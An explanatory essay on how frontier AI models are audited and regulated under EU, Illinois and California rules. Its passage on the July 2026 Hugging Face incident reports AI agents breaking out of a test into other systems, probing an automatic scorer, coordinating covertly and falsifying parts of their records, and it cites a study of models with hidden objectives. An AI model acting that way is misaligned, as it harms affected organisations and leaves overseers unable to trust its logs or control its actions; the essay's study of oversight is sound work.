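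The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the practical details. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* that, to prepare the regulation, the Commission had a network of evaluators review outside assessments of leading companies' models.

1. The Commission issues a decision that specifies the access it wants and the deadline. It may set minimum technical requirements, such as how quickly the model must respond, so that a developer cannot frustrate the test with a slow connection.
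2. The developer provides the access. This can extend to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour), its source code, the computers it runs on, and everything that the developer's own employees can use.
3. If the Commission asks, the developer switches off any logging that would record what the testers do.
4. The Commission's staff or its appointed experts run the evaluation.

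Without the third step, a developer could read the regulator's questions in its logs and train the next model on them. The rules also grant far more access than outside evaluators can usually expect. In comments on an earlier draft, the Future of Life Institute (2026) warned that limited access affects both how rigorous evaluations are and how much people can trust them.

When choosing experts, the Commission must consider whether they share ownership, management, staff or resources with developers, and any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract counts against an expert but does not automatically disqualify them. Developers may object to an expert, and the Commission may dismiss one whose independence is in serious doubt.

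The regulation covers access, experts, procedure and confidentiality, and the Commission decides the rest, including how to design the tests, case by case. The Commission can therefore adapt its tests and keep them secret, but a developer cannot know in advance what its model will face. The procedure for fines partly offsets this uncertainty. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. In an emergency, if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests a breach of the Act, it can act sooner and temporarily keep a model off the market.

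### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

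Some of the requests were about copyright and training data. Others covered security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, from the certification company Nemko, adds that the Commission asked what access companies had given to outside evaluators and what they had done about the evaluators' safety recommendations. No single auditor could ask the whole industry those questions. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that all the companies had replied by November and that the AI Office was analysing the answers (Diário de Notícias, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*).

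The Commission was dealing with incidents from the summer in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was also building its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely on developers' accounts. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control, according to the European Commission.

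On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them, which had affected Europe and what the companies had changed since. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked a complete picture. In remarks also reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing.

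Her account weakens the claim that a regulator sees everything, because a regulator that depends on companies' reports knows only what they have noticed and chosen to tell it. It could learn more by testing models itself, but a test of a finished model would not necessarily reveal what happened in a laboratory months earlier. The incidents also raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). If it doesn't, a regulator can't extend its own jurisdiction to cover them, even though it can rewrite its methods without a new statute.

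In November a group of civil-society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament wrote an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The signatories urged that the Commission follow its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked for public capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

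The European Commission's AI Office still has little capacity. Before its enforcement powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and sought outside contractors for technical help, including with evaluating AI agents. If contractors end up designing the tests, private experts will again help choose the methods, though at public expense.

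### The yearly audits of online platforms

The EU has longer experience of regulating audits of large online platforms and search engines. Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the law, which include assessing and reducing the risks its service creates for children, elections and public health. The auditor then gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must recommend improvements, and the company has a month to adopt them or explain why it will not.

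The Commission set out how to conduct these audits in Delegated Regulation 2024/436. It fixed the form of the report and the level of confidence the auditor must reach, called reasonable assurance, which means high but not absolute. Auditors must also analyse three risks: that a breach occurs (inherent risk), that the platform's own controls fail to catch it (control risk), and that the auditor then misses it too (detection risk). Accountants often multiply the three:

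audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose an auditor puts the chance of a breach at 40% and the chance that the platform's controls miss it at 50%. To keep the risk of an undetected breach at 5%, the auditor needs tests that would miss no more than a quarter of the breaches that the controls miss, because 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.05. If the platform's controls were better, weaker tests would be enough. The formula gives auditors a common way to decide how rigorous their tests must be, but they still have to estimate the first two figures themselves.

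The regulation leaves the auditor to choose most of the tests and samples and decide how large an error must be to matter. It also sets no benchmark for many of the duties. For example, platforms must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they find, but neither the Act nor the regulation specifies how much harm may remain. Instead, the platform must give the auditor any benchmarks it already uses to judge its own compliance.

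An auditor with no other standard has an obvious reason to use the platform's own. If one platform aims to answer urgent complaints within a day and another within a week, each could meet its own target and receive a positive opinion. The two reports would follow the same template, so a reader might easily assume the auditors had measured the same thing.

Large accounting firms produced most of the first reports, which appeared in late 2024. These firms are used to working from detailed accounting standards that define a correct set of figures, but no equivalent standard existed for judging whether a risk to elections was well managed.

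Frontier developers under the Code of Practice also write their own criteria for acceptable risk. If the Commission ever required full audits of them under rules like these, auditors could end up certifying that each company had met a target it set for itself. A regulator could avoid this by setting a few minimum benchmarks before the first audit, even if it let auditors choose their tests.

### Political pressure

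A government that wants its companies to lead in AI may press its regulator to make the tests easier, and one that wants to look tough may press it to fail a system. Even an agency with its own laboratory can face this pressure, because the government controls its budget and usually appoints its head.

In Brussels the conflict exists within the AI Office, which both enforces the Act and works to promote AI. When it briefed an advisory forum in November, it reported on both its enforcement and its innovation work, according to Uuk. If it found a popular model unsafe, European businesses that depended on the model would object, including some that the office was trying to help.

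One way to deter interference is to give outsiders a formal role. The scientific panel can send the AI Office an alert that leads to an evaluation, and most of its members are academics who serve in a personal capacity. But they serve renewable two-year terms, so a member who hopes to stay may hesitate to embarrass the Commission. Publishing the methods, and the reasons for every change, would probably do more to deter interference. A regulator can publish the scoring rules and pass marks while keeping the test questions secret.

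### Capture by industry

Regulators can also come to serve the companies they supervise, a problem known as capture. This can happen without corruption, because developers know more about their models than anyone else, and a regulator that needs their help to build a test may gradually adopt their view of what is dangerous. etailment reported that the Commission has been in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about its test environments. The Commission could hardly build these environments without that contact, but the companies will learn something about how it intends to test them.

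The Code's lack of numerical targets looks suspicious because developers benefit from vague duties. That does not prove that developers caused the omission. There was also a good technical reason to avoid fixed numbers, as nobody had established which numbers would indicate safety.

Supporters of a regulator can answer that the alternatives are no better protected against capture. Lobbyists narrowed New York City's hiring law before a regulator was involved, and an auditor paid by the developer has a more direct reason to please it. A regulator with access to the weights can at least check a company's claims for itself. If it never uses that access, it will have little defence against capture, so the number of evaluations the Commission carries out under Article 92 will matter more than the breadth of its powers.

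### Caution and checklists

Officials may also prefer tests that are easy to defend. If a regulator approves a model that later causes harm, the public will ask why, and it is safer for officials to point to a completed checklist than to a judgement call. Over time, the agency may add items to the checklist without removing any, and developers may learn to do only what it requires.

Tests that are easy to standardise are especially likely to end up on such a list. In July 2026, a network of government AI institutes published a guide to good practice that concentrated on existing automated evaluations, such as multiple-choice questions (NAAIMES, 2026). This was a sensible place to start, because outside evaluators can run such tests cheaply and repeat them. But a regulator that turned the guide into a complete set of requirements would leave out slower and costlier trials with human participants,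 such as the biology experiment.

The institutes advise evaluators to go beyond a checklist by continuing to improve their elicitation and reporting how uncertain their results are, according to UK AISI. To avoid rigidity, the Code also ties most duties to the state of the art, which advances as methods improve. Samwald and colleagues add that if a developer can show that a more efficient method is at least as safe, others should consider adopting it.

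The drawback of this flexibility is that a developer can always argue that its own method is state of the art. Europe's current problem is closer to this than to excessive box-ticking, because the Code contains few fixed tests that a company could complete mechanically or clearly fail. A regulator could address both problems by requiring a short set of common tests from every developer and leaving the rest of the evaluation open. It would also need to set a review date for each common test, so that an official could remove an outdated one without being blamed for relaxing the rules.

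## The case for letting auditors choose their methods

A regulator that wants a short list of common tests still has to choose them, and people who run such tests for a living have much of the knowledge it needs. Hong and colleagues, for example, could lower a pass mark that proved too strict in practice. If the pass mark had been in a regulation, an agency would have had to amend the regulation first.

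NIST, the US government's standards agency, similarly does not expect to prescribe methods for AI testing while they are changing so fast. Its outline for a testing standard proposes a general framework to help testers design their own approach. But the outline covers all kinds of AI testing, and a standard for something narrower, such as laboratory trials with novices, might be easier to write.

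A fixed method also covers only the dangers its designers thought of. *Frontier AI Auditing* compares AI audits to penetration testing, in which a company hires specialists to break into its computer systems. The specialists look for failures nobody expected and combine small weaknesses into a serious attack. They could hardly do this by working through a list of documented requirements. An auditor who notices something odd in a model needs the same freedom to investigate it.

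Using a variety of methods also protects against shared mistakes. Suppose any one method has a 40% chance of missing a certain dangerous ability. If three auditors all use the same method, they will tend to miss it together, and the chance that nobody finds it stays close to 40%. If they use different methods whose mistakes are unrelated, that chance falls to 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%. The true figure would lie somewhere in between, because auditors read the same research and often use the same tools. Auditors could also learn over time which methods find the most problems, but only if several of them test the same model and publish enough detail for others to compare the methods.

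Finally, an auditor who must use the developer's tests will inherit the flaws in those tests. Even the developers' own Frontier Model Forum lists "methodological independence" as a benefit of outside assessment.

### An inquiry designed after the event

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. No standard existed for investigating such an event. The Decoder reported that METR was calling on companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. Within days, METR had a chance to try this approach.

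Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) agreed seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July for their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits. Six of the questions resembled ones in METR's own proposal, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had, how they reasoned, and whether they worked together or hid what they were doing. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour.

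The researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice and they spent six. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the model that was mainly responsible, because OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers could not use it either. They had no direct access to OpenAI's data, but they could ask for more, and OpenAI supplied it several times. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the material.

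The method changed during the work. The researchers started with about 285 transcripts, which are records of an agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the break-in, so they were a poor guide to what the other agents had been doing. When the researchers pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI searched more broadly for every agent that had used a certain unauthorised message board and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had.

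To find out how much was still missing, the researchers drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The transcripts did not show when each action took place, so the researchers devised a way to reconstruct the times and checked it against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Nobody could have written these steps into a standard beforehand, because they depended on how these agents had communicated.

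The inquiry also changed the explanation of the incident. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had first reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified parts of the record. The falsifications were small experiments, but they give auditors reason not to assume that a developer's logs are reliable.

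Cotra said the team learned how the agents had organised themselves only on its last day at OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The researchers would have published a much less accurate account if OpenAI had held them to the two days first agreed.

### The limits of the inquiry

Some of the limits came from the size of the task. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the researchers had to rely on AI to read them. The AI tools produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the researchers could only spot-check, and the researchers did not notice some of the tools' errors for some time. Wijk told The Indian Express that the tools were "very credulous" and often came to accept the rogue agents' reasoning.

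OpenAI also limited the inquiry's scope. The inquiry covered 26 June to 13 July, and almost all of the data came from the final week. It left out earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's safeguards and its plans for repair. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, which had a staff member on the inquiry, said that it had arguably missed the most important parts.

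OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. For example, it allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the cuts they describe, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stand by their findings, but admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their editing decisions.

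This was an investigation rather than an audit in the strict sense, because the researchers had no criteria against which to judge OpenAI. It is still good evidence that outsiders need to be able to design their own analysis. But the researchers could do so only within a scope that OpenAI had approved, and they could not have learned what happened after 13 July, whatever methods they chose.

OpenAI has kept much of this control in its later arrangements. In November it announced assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study AI models for safety risks. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) compares the terms, and notes that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Apollo will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI may withhold information for reasons such as security or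 intellectual property, and will choose which staff Apollo can interview. Transluce may have access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

In October, METR proposed that assessors should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed. If two of the four organisations reach different conclusions, readers will struggle to tell whether the method or the access caused the difference.

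### Auditing the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* links an auditor's freedom to the access it receives. Miles Brundage of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits, led the paper. It has nearly 50 authors, not all of whom endorse every claim. Several work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, and so have an interest in a larger role for outside assessors.

The paper proposes that auditors cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. According to the paper, the California and New York laws omit the last of these. Auditors would judge a company against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice.

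The paper mainly recommends auditing the whole company, because an auditor can be right about one model and still give a misleading picture of the company. It calls this an abstraction error and gives several examples. The auditor might examine the best-known product while a less restricted internal model poses a greater risk. The developer might change the product after the test by relaxing a filter or adding a tool. A model that refuses a harmful request in conversation might still help carry it out as part of a larger automated system. A company might also protect its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly, so anyone who stole them could run the model without the safeguards.

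The Hugging Face incident supports this recommendation. The agents were taking an internal test, and one of the models was not on sale, so auditors limited to OpenAI's products would have had no reason to examine that test.

Auditors would examine a company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. A company that cannot account for how it used its computers may have trained an undisclosed model, or may simply keep poor records. Knowing who wrote a safety document, and what pressure they were under, helps an auditor decide how far to trust it.

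Auditors would choose their own metrics and elicitation methods, decide what counts as success or failure, and widen the inquiry if they found something unexpected. In return, they would follow a standard sequence of steps, apply criteria set in advance, and record enough for another auditor to repeat the work. The paper also recommends that auditors register their test plans before they know the results. Registration could conflict with the freedom to change direction, but auditors could handle this as medical researchers do, by reporting planned analyses separately from those they thought of later.

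The developer would promise not to view, keep or train models on an auditor's test questions without permission. The auditor could plant distinctive phrases among the questions to help reveal later whether the developer had broken that promise. If a developer refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. Some of the necessary technology is immature. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried out a secure system that protects both the developer's model and the tester's questions, but only on small models not in commercial use.

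Audit conclusions would also expire. An auditor might review governance once a year, run extra checks after a major release or incident, and automatically monitor the fastest-changing parts of a product. A material change would suspend or downgrade the certificate, but experts do not yet agree on how large a change must be to count as material.

The paper argues for private auditors over government ones because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with new models. It also argues that private auditing would keep any single institution from holding too much power over AI. Under its proposal, governments would still set minimum requirements for competence and independence and punish negligent auditors.

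### Four assurance levels

The paper grades audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL), from 1 to 4. The cost estimates in the table are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration and cost | What the auditor can examine | What the audit may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; written statements and some interviews | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed models; deliberate concealment |
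| AAL-2 (moderate) | At least several months; about $1 million or more | Some of the models' internal workings; samples of training records; past incidents; decisions on safety; staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, weights and training data; any process or decision; internal messages about safety | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
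| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, with records that reveal tampering, inspections at short notice and several independent teams | Entirely new ways to evade checks; unknown flaws in established encryption |

The levels determine what an auditor can reasonably claim but leave the choice of tests open. After an AAL-1 audit, the auditor could report that it had found no evidence in three weeks that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. After an AAL-2 audit, it could report that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its rules for releasing the model. It could claim to know about every major training run only at AAL-3 or above. Two auditors could use different methods at the same level, and a reader would still have some idea of how much to rely on each.

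Independence requirements also become stricter at higher levels. An AAL-1 auditor would disclose its conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, auditors also could not depend on a single client for their income, and would have to wait before moving between the auditing firm and the developer. From AAL-3 up, someone other than the developer would pay for the audit.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It counts METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from its models among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026, it expected AAL-2 to be practical by mid-year. It suggested that AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if companies and funders invested heavily, but called both dates uncertain.

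A single grade, however, can hide differences in access, time and depth. In the Hugging Face inquiry, METR had detailed records of an incident and interviews with staff, which are typical of AAL-2. But it had only six days and could not run the main model, both of which fell short of AAL-1. If developers continue to offer such uneven terms, auditors will need to report access, time and depth separately alongside the overall level. The levels are also based on reasoning and comparisons with other industries, because there have been too few frontier audits to show how much more auditors find in an expensive one.

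### Standards written by the profession

Auditors can limit one another's discretion without waiting for a government. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI, has published AEF-1, which *Frontier AI Auditing* describes as the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI. Under AEF-1, a developer may not make payment depend on the result, and the evaluator must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. The standard also protects the evaluator's freedom to choose metrics and elicitation methods and to decide what counts as a failure. The Forum recommends AEF-1 as a baseline for contracts between evaluators and developers.

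AEF-1 therefore standardises the conditions auditors work under more than the tests they run. That is probably the right order, because evaluators can already say what independence requires but don't yet know which tests best predict real harm. If OpenAI's four assessors all had contracts with the same minimum terms, their findings would be much easier to compare, even if their methods differed.

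American accountants began in a similar way. In 1938 investigators discovered that McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had reported large stocks of goods that did not exist, and that its auditors had never physically checked the stock. The following year the American Institute of Accountants told auditors to observe the counting of stock and to confirm debts with the customers who owed them. In 1948 its members approved a short set of "generally accepted auditing standards", which required auditors to be trained, independent and careful, and to gather enough evidence to support their opinion. Auditors still chose their samples and most of their procedures.

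The accounting profession wrote the standards for public-company audits until the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, which had the same auditor, Arthur Andersen. Congress concluded that auditors could not be left to police themselves, and the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 gave the job of setting standards to a new nonprofit, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. The PCAOB also inspects audit firms and can punish them. It started by adopting the profession's existing standards on an interim basis, so at first the reform changed who enforced the rules much more than how auditors worked.

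*Frontier AI Auditing* cites research in which audits improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings, and other work suggesting that public disclosure of an audit's terms may help. But it also reports that conflicts of interest have persisted, and that attention to procedure can lead auditors to overlook larger problems. Many people also assume that an audit rules out fraud, which auditors don't promise.

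Accounting therefore offers a good precedent for letting professionals choose their methods under general standards, but not for letting them enforce those standards alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar standards board for AI, an "auditor of auditors". The nonprofit board could discipline auditors, for example by withdrawing their accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. Working auditors could contribute what they learn, and the board could update its standards without a new statute.

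Early board members would have little experience to draw on. Accountants had been auditing companies for decades before they agreed on general standards, whereas frontier AI auditing in its full sense does not exist yet, according to the paper. A board might turn the habits of a few small organisations into rules for everyone. It would do less damage if it began with rules on access, record-keeping and disclosure, and waited for evidence before favouring particular tests.

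### The Illinois law

Earlier attempts to require audits of frontier developers failed in California. In 2024 the governor vetoed SB 1047, which included yearly audits, and in 2025 legislators removed an audit requirement from its successor, SB 53, before passing it. Illinois has since enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The engrossed text, which preceded the signed law, requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028.

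The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier AI safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor's report must describe the methodology and the information reviewed, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The lead auditor must sign it.

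In accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" refers to published texts, and a court can check an auditor's work against them. Frontier AI has no equivalent texts. An auditor in Illinois could borrow the accountants' general principles about planning and evidence, but these would help more in checking whether a company kept its promises than in judging a test for bioweapons risk, where they would be of little use.

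The auditor could also rely on AEF-1 or on the July guide from NAAIMES, the network of government AI institutes, whose members include the United States. Both are mainly about evaluations, while the Illinois audit is about compliance. The audit clause does not specify which source takes priority or who should decide, so in practice the auditor has wide discretion.

The auditor has much less discretion over the criteria. It judges whether the developer has written, published and followed a safety framework, as a section of the law requires. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but the law does not specify how strict those thresholds must be.

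Suppose one developer promises to add safeguards if a model makes novices 50% more likely to succeed at a dangerous laboratory task, and another promises to do so only if it makes them ten times as likely. If a model doubled the chance, only the first developer would have to add them. An auditor could correctly find that both had complied if the first added safeguards and the second did nothing.

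Developers know their own systems best and can write specific commitments that suit those systems. These are easier to audit than a general duty to be safe. Because frameworks are public, outsiders can compare them and criticise weak ones. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The law also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, so developers cannot use a narrower definition to exclude such dangers. It also prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

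Auditing a company against its own framework favours companies that promise little. Public criticism may not correct this, especially if customers care more about price and performance. The auditor has to recommend improvements to the developer's compliance procedures, but does not have to assess whether the framework itself is adequate. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that the auditor also judge the company against industry best practice, which would allow the auditor to object to a weak threshold.

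The arrangement is defensible for the first few years, while nobody can say with confidence where the thresholds should be. It would be much stronger if the auditor had to publish an opinion on whether the framework is adequate. That opinion need not carry a penalty, but readers of the report would learn from it whether the developer had passed a demanding standard or an easy one.

The extent of the auditor's access is also unclear. The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the text does not mention running tests on a model or interviewing staff, so an auditor and a developer could disagree about whether the right of access covers them. Developers may also require auditors to read documents on the premises and may restrict note-taking. Under a narrow reading, the yearly audit would mainly be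 a document review, less thorough than AAL-2.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It must also give the state's emergency management agency and attorney general access to the report on request, but it may redact that version too, for example to protect trade secrets. Officials may therefore have trouble checking whether an auditor chose a suitable method, even though the auditor has to describe it.

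## The case for approving auditors and the methods they propose

Under a fourth arrangement, officials would examine an auditor's methods before anyone used them, whereas in Illinois the state can learn of them only after the audit. The government would state the result it wants, such as an acceptable level of catastrophic risk, and private organisations would propose ways to check whether a developer has achieved it. The government would approve the organisations with convincing proposals, supervise them and remove any that did poor work. Developers would hire their auditors from among the approved organisations.

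Suppose the government decides that no model may double a novice's chance of success at a dangerous laboratory task. One organisation might propose an eight-week trial like Hong and colleagues' biology experiment, and another a cheaper study in which biologists grade novices' written plans. The public's representatives would decide how much risk to accept and specialists would design the tests, but an official would still have to judge whether written plans are a fair substitute for laboratory work.

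### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the theory in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that governments lack the specialised knowledge to write good technical rules for AI, and that companies that regulate themselves do not answer to the public. They propose that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one of them.

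The private regulators would compete for customers, which would give them a reason to look for cheaper and better ways of checking a system. Competition alone would also reward the most lenient regulator, so the government has to measure results and take away the licence of any regulator whose customers miss the target. With self-driving cars, for example, it could set a maximum accident rate and leave the private regulators to work out how to achieve it. A lenient regulator's customers would soon exceed that rate.

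This works only if the government can tell a good method from a bad one. Cars crash often enough for officials to count the crashes, but AI catastrophes should be rare even if the audits are poor. Suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year if its auditor uses a good method, and a 1% chance if the method is bad. The government watches ten developers for five years, or 50 developer-years in all. The chance that it sees no catastrophe is:

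good method: 0.999^50 ≈ 95%

bad method: 0.99^50 ≈ 61%

So even if every auditor used the bad method, which makes a catastrophe ten times as likely, the government would probably see nothing wrong. It would have to judge the methods in some other way.

A licensing agency could test applicants by planting a fault in a model and seeing who finds it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a similar test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover what it was. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth failed, but it could only send the model questions and read its answers. An exam like this would show only whether applicants can find the kinds of fault that the agency knows how to plant.

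In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han used a mathematical model to study private regulators' incentives in such a market. They warn against rewarding regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour, because companies would adapt to the level of scrutiny and regulators would have little reason to improve. They recommend paying regulators by default, but withholding the reward when the government finds that a regulator missed something it should have caught. This again requires a government that can discover what private regulators miss.

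### California's changes of mind

Successive versions of California's SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, differed on who sets the audit method. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification organizations (IVOs), sponsored the bill.

In 2025, the bill would have had the state's Department of Justice designate private bodies, then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, to certify AI models under their own plans. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification. A cost estimate in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) still refers to this presumption, but the analysis does not list it among the provisions of the January 2026 bill.

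The official analyses from January and July do not identify anyone who asked for the presumption to be removed. One plausible source of pressure is the Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the bill and whose members represent injured people. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, also opposed it and complained in January that the framework "lacks clear incentives".

The January version gave a new state commission the power to designate IVOs. Each applicant had to submit a plan, and the commission had to determine whether it would ensure acceptable mitigation of risk. An approved IVO could certify models, withdraw certificates and adopt regulations. Of the four versions, this one gave private bodies the most freedom to write the rules while still requiring the state to judge their methods. Fathom argued that IVOs could adjust their oversight as technology and risks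 changed, and compared them to the Financial Accounting Standards Board. The comparison is weak because the board writes a single set of accounting standards for American companies, whereas each IVO would bring its own.

By June, the bill called for the state to write the standards itself. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a seven-member commission that would publish "minimum compliance standards" for meeting state law and "advanced safety standards" that went well beyond it. Outside experts could submit advanced standards for the commission to evaluate. IVOs would be auditors with enough expertise to apply the advanced standards. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported this division of labour because a standing body could update the standards without a new statute.

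The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to judge audit methods in fields as different as healthcare, finance and transport. It also asked whether the standards would be advice or would work as regulations in practice. If they worked as regulations, it said, the commission should have to give notice, take comments and face judicial review. The committee's staff suggested additional staff, expert working groups and a formal rulemaking process.

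Some other requests led directly to amendments. Encode, an AI safety group, worried that the governor would appoint too many of the members, so McNerney agreed to let each house of the legislature appoint one. The committee attributes other changes to "stakeholder feedback" without naming the stakeholders. One made an audit relevant but not conclusive in court. Another required the commission to align its work with existing audit standards as far as practicable.

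Legislators then removed the commission, and the Senate approved the Assembly's changes on 30 August by 37 votes to 0. The removal resolved the Chamber's complaint about the seven members, but the Chamber may not have caused it.

| Version of SB 813 | Who approves the private bodies | Who writes the methods | Effect in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Department of Justice | The private body | Presumption that a certified developer took reasonable care |
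| January 2026 | New state commission | The private body, in a plan that the commission assesses | None among the listed provisions |
| June 2026, with the July amendments | State agency, using the commission's criteria | Mainly the commission | Relevant but not conclusive |
| Law of September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | The applicant | Relevant but not conclusive |

### What the California law approves

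The governor signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires applicants to submit "the benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" they propose to use. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for approval, and procedures for suspending or removing an independent verification organization (IVO). The agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

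Applicants must describe their methods, but the law does not expressly require the agency to find that those methods work. The questions the agency must consider are mostly about the auditor: whether it can assess risks and identify suitable metrics, has enough technical expertise, and is independent. In January, the commission would have had to decide whether the applicant's plan would ensure acceptable mitigation of risk. The agency could still write a similar test into its criteria, but it could also approve a well-qualified applicant without closely examining its proposed methods.

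When deciding whether to remove an IVO, the agency must consider matters such as misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity. This list also omits outdated methods, although an IVO that used them might be failing to "adhere to appropriate standards". Each IVO must report every year on its standards and methodologies, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. If the agency takes all the time it is allowed, the first reports will not arrive before 2029.

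No developer has to use an IVO. Under the law, an audit is relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system if the auditor followed "a standard identified under this chapter". That phrase made more sense when a commission was going to publish standards. A court may now have to decide whether an applicant's own methodology counts as such a standard once the agency approves the applicant.

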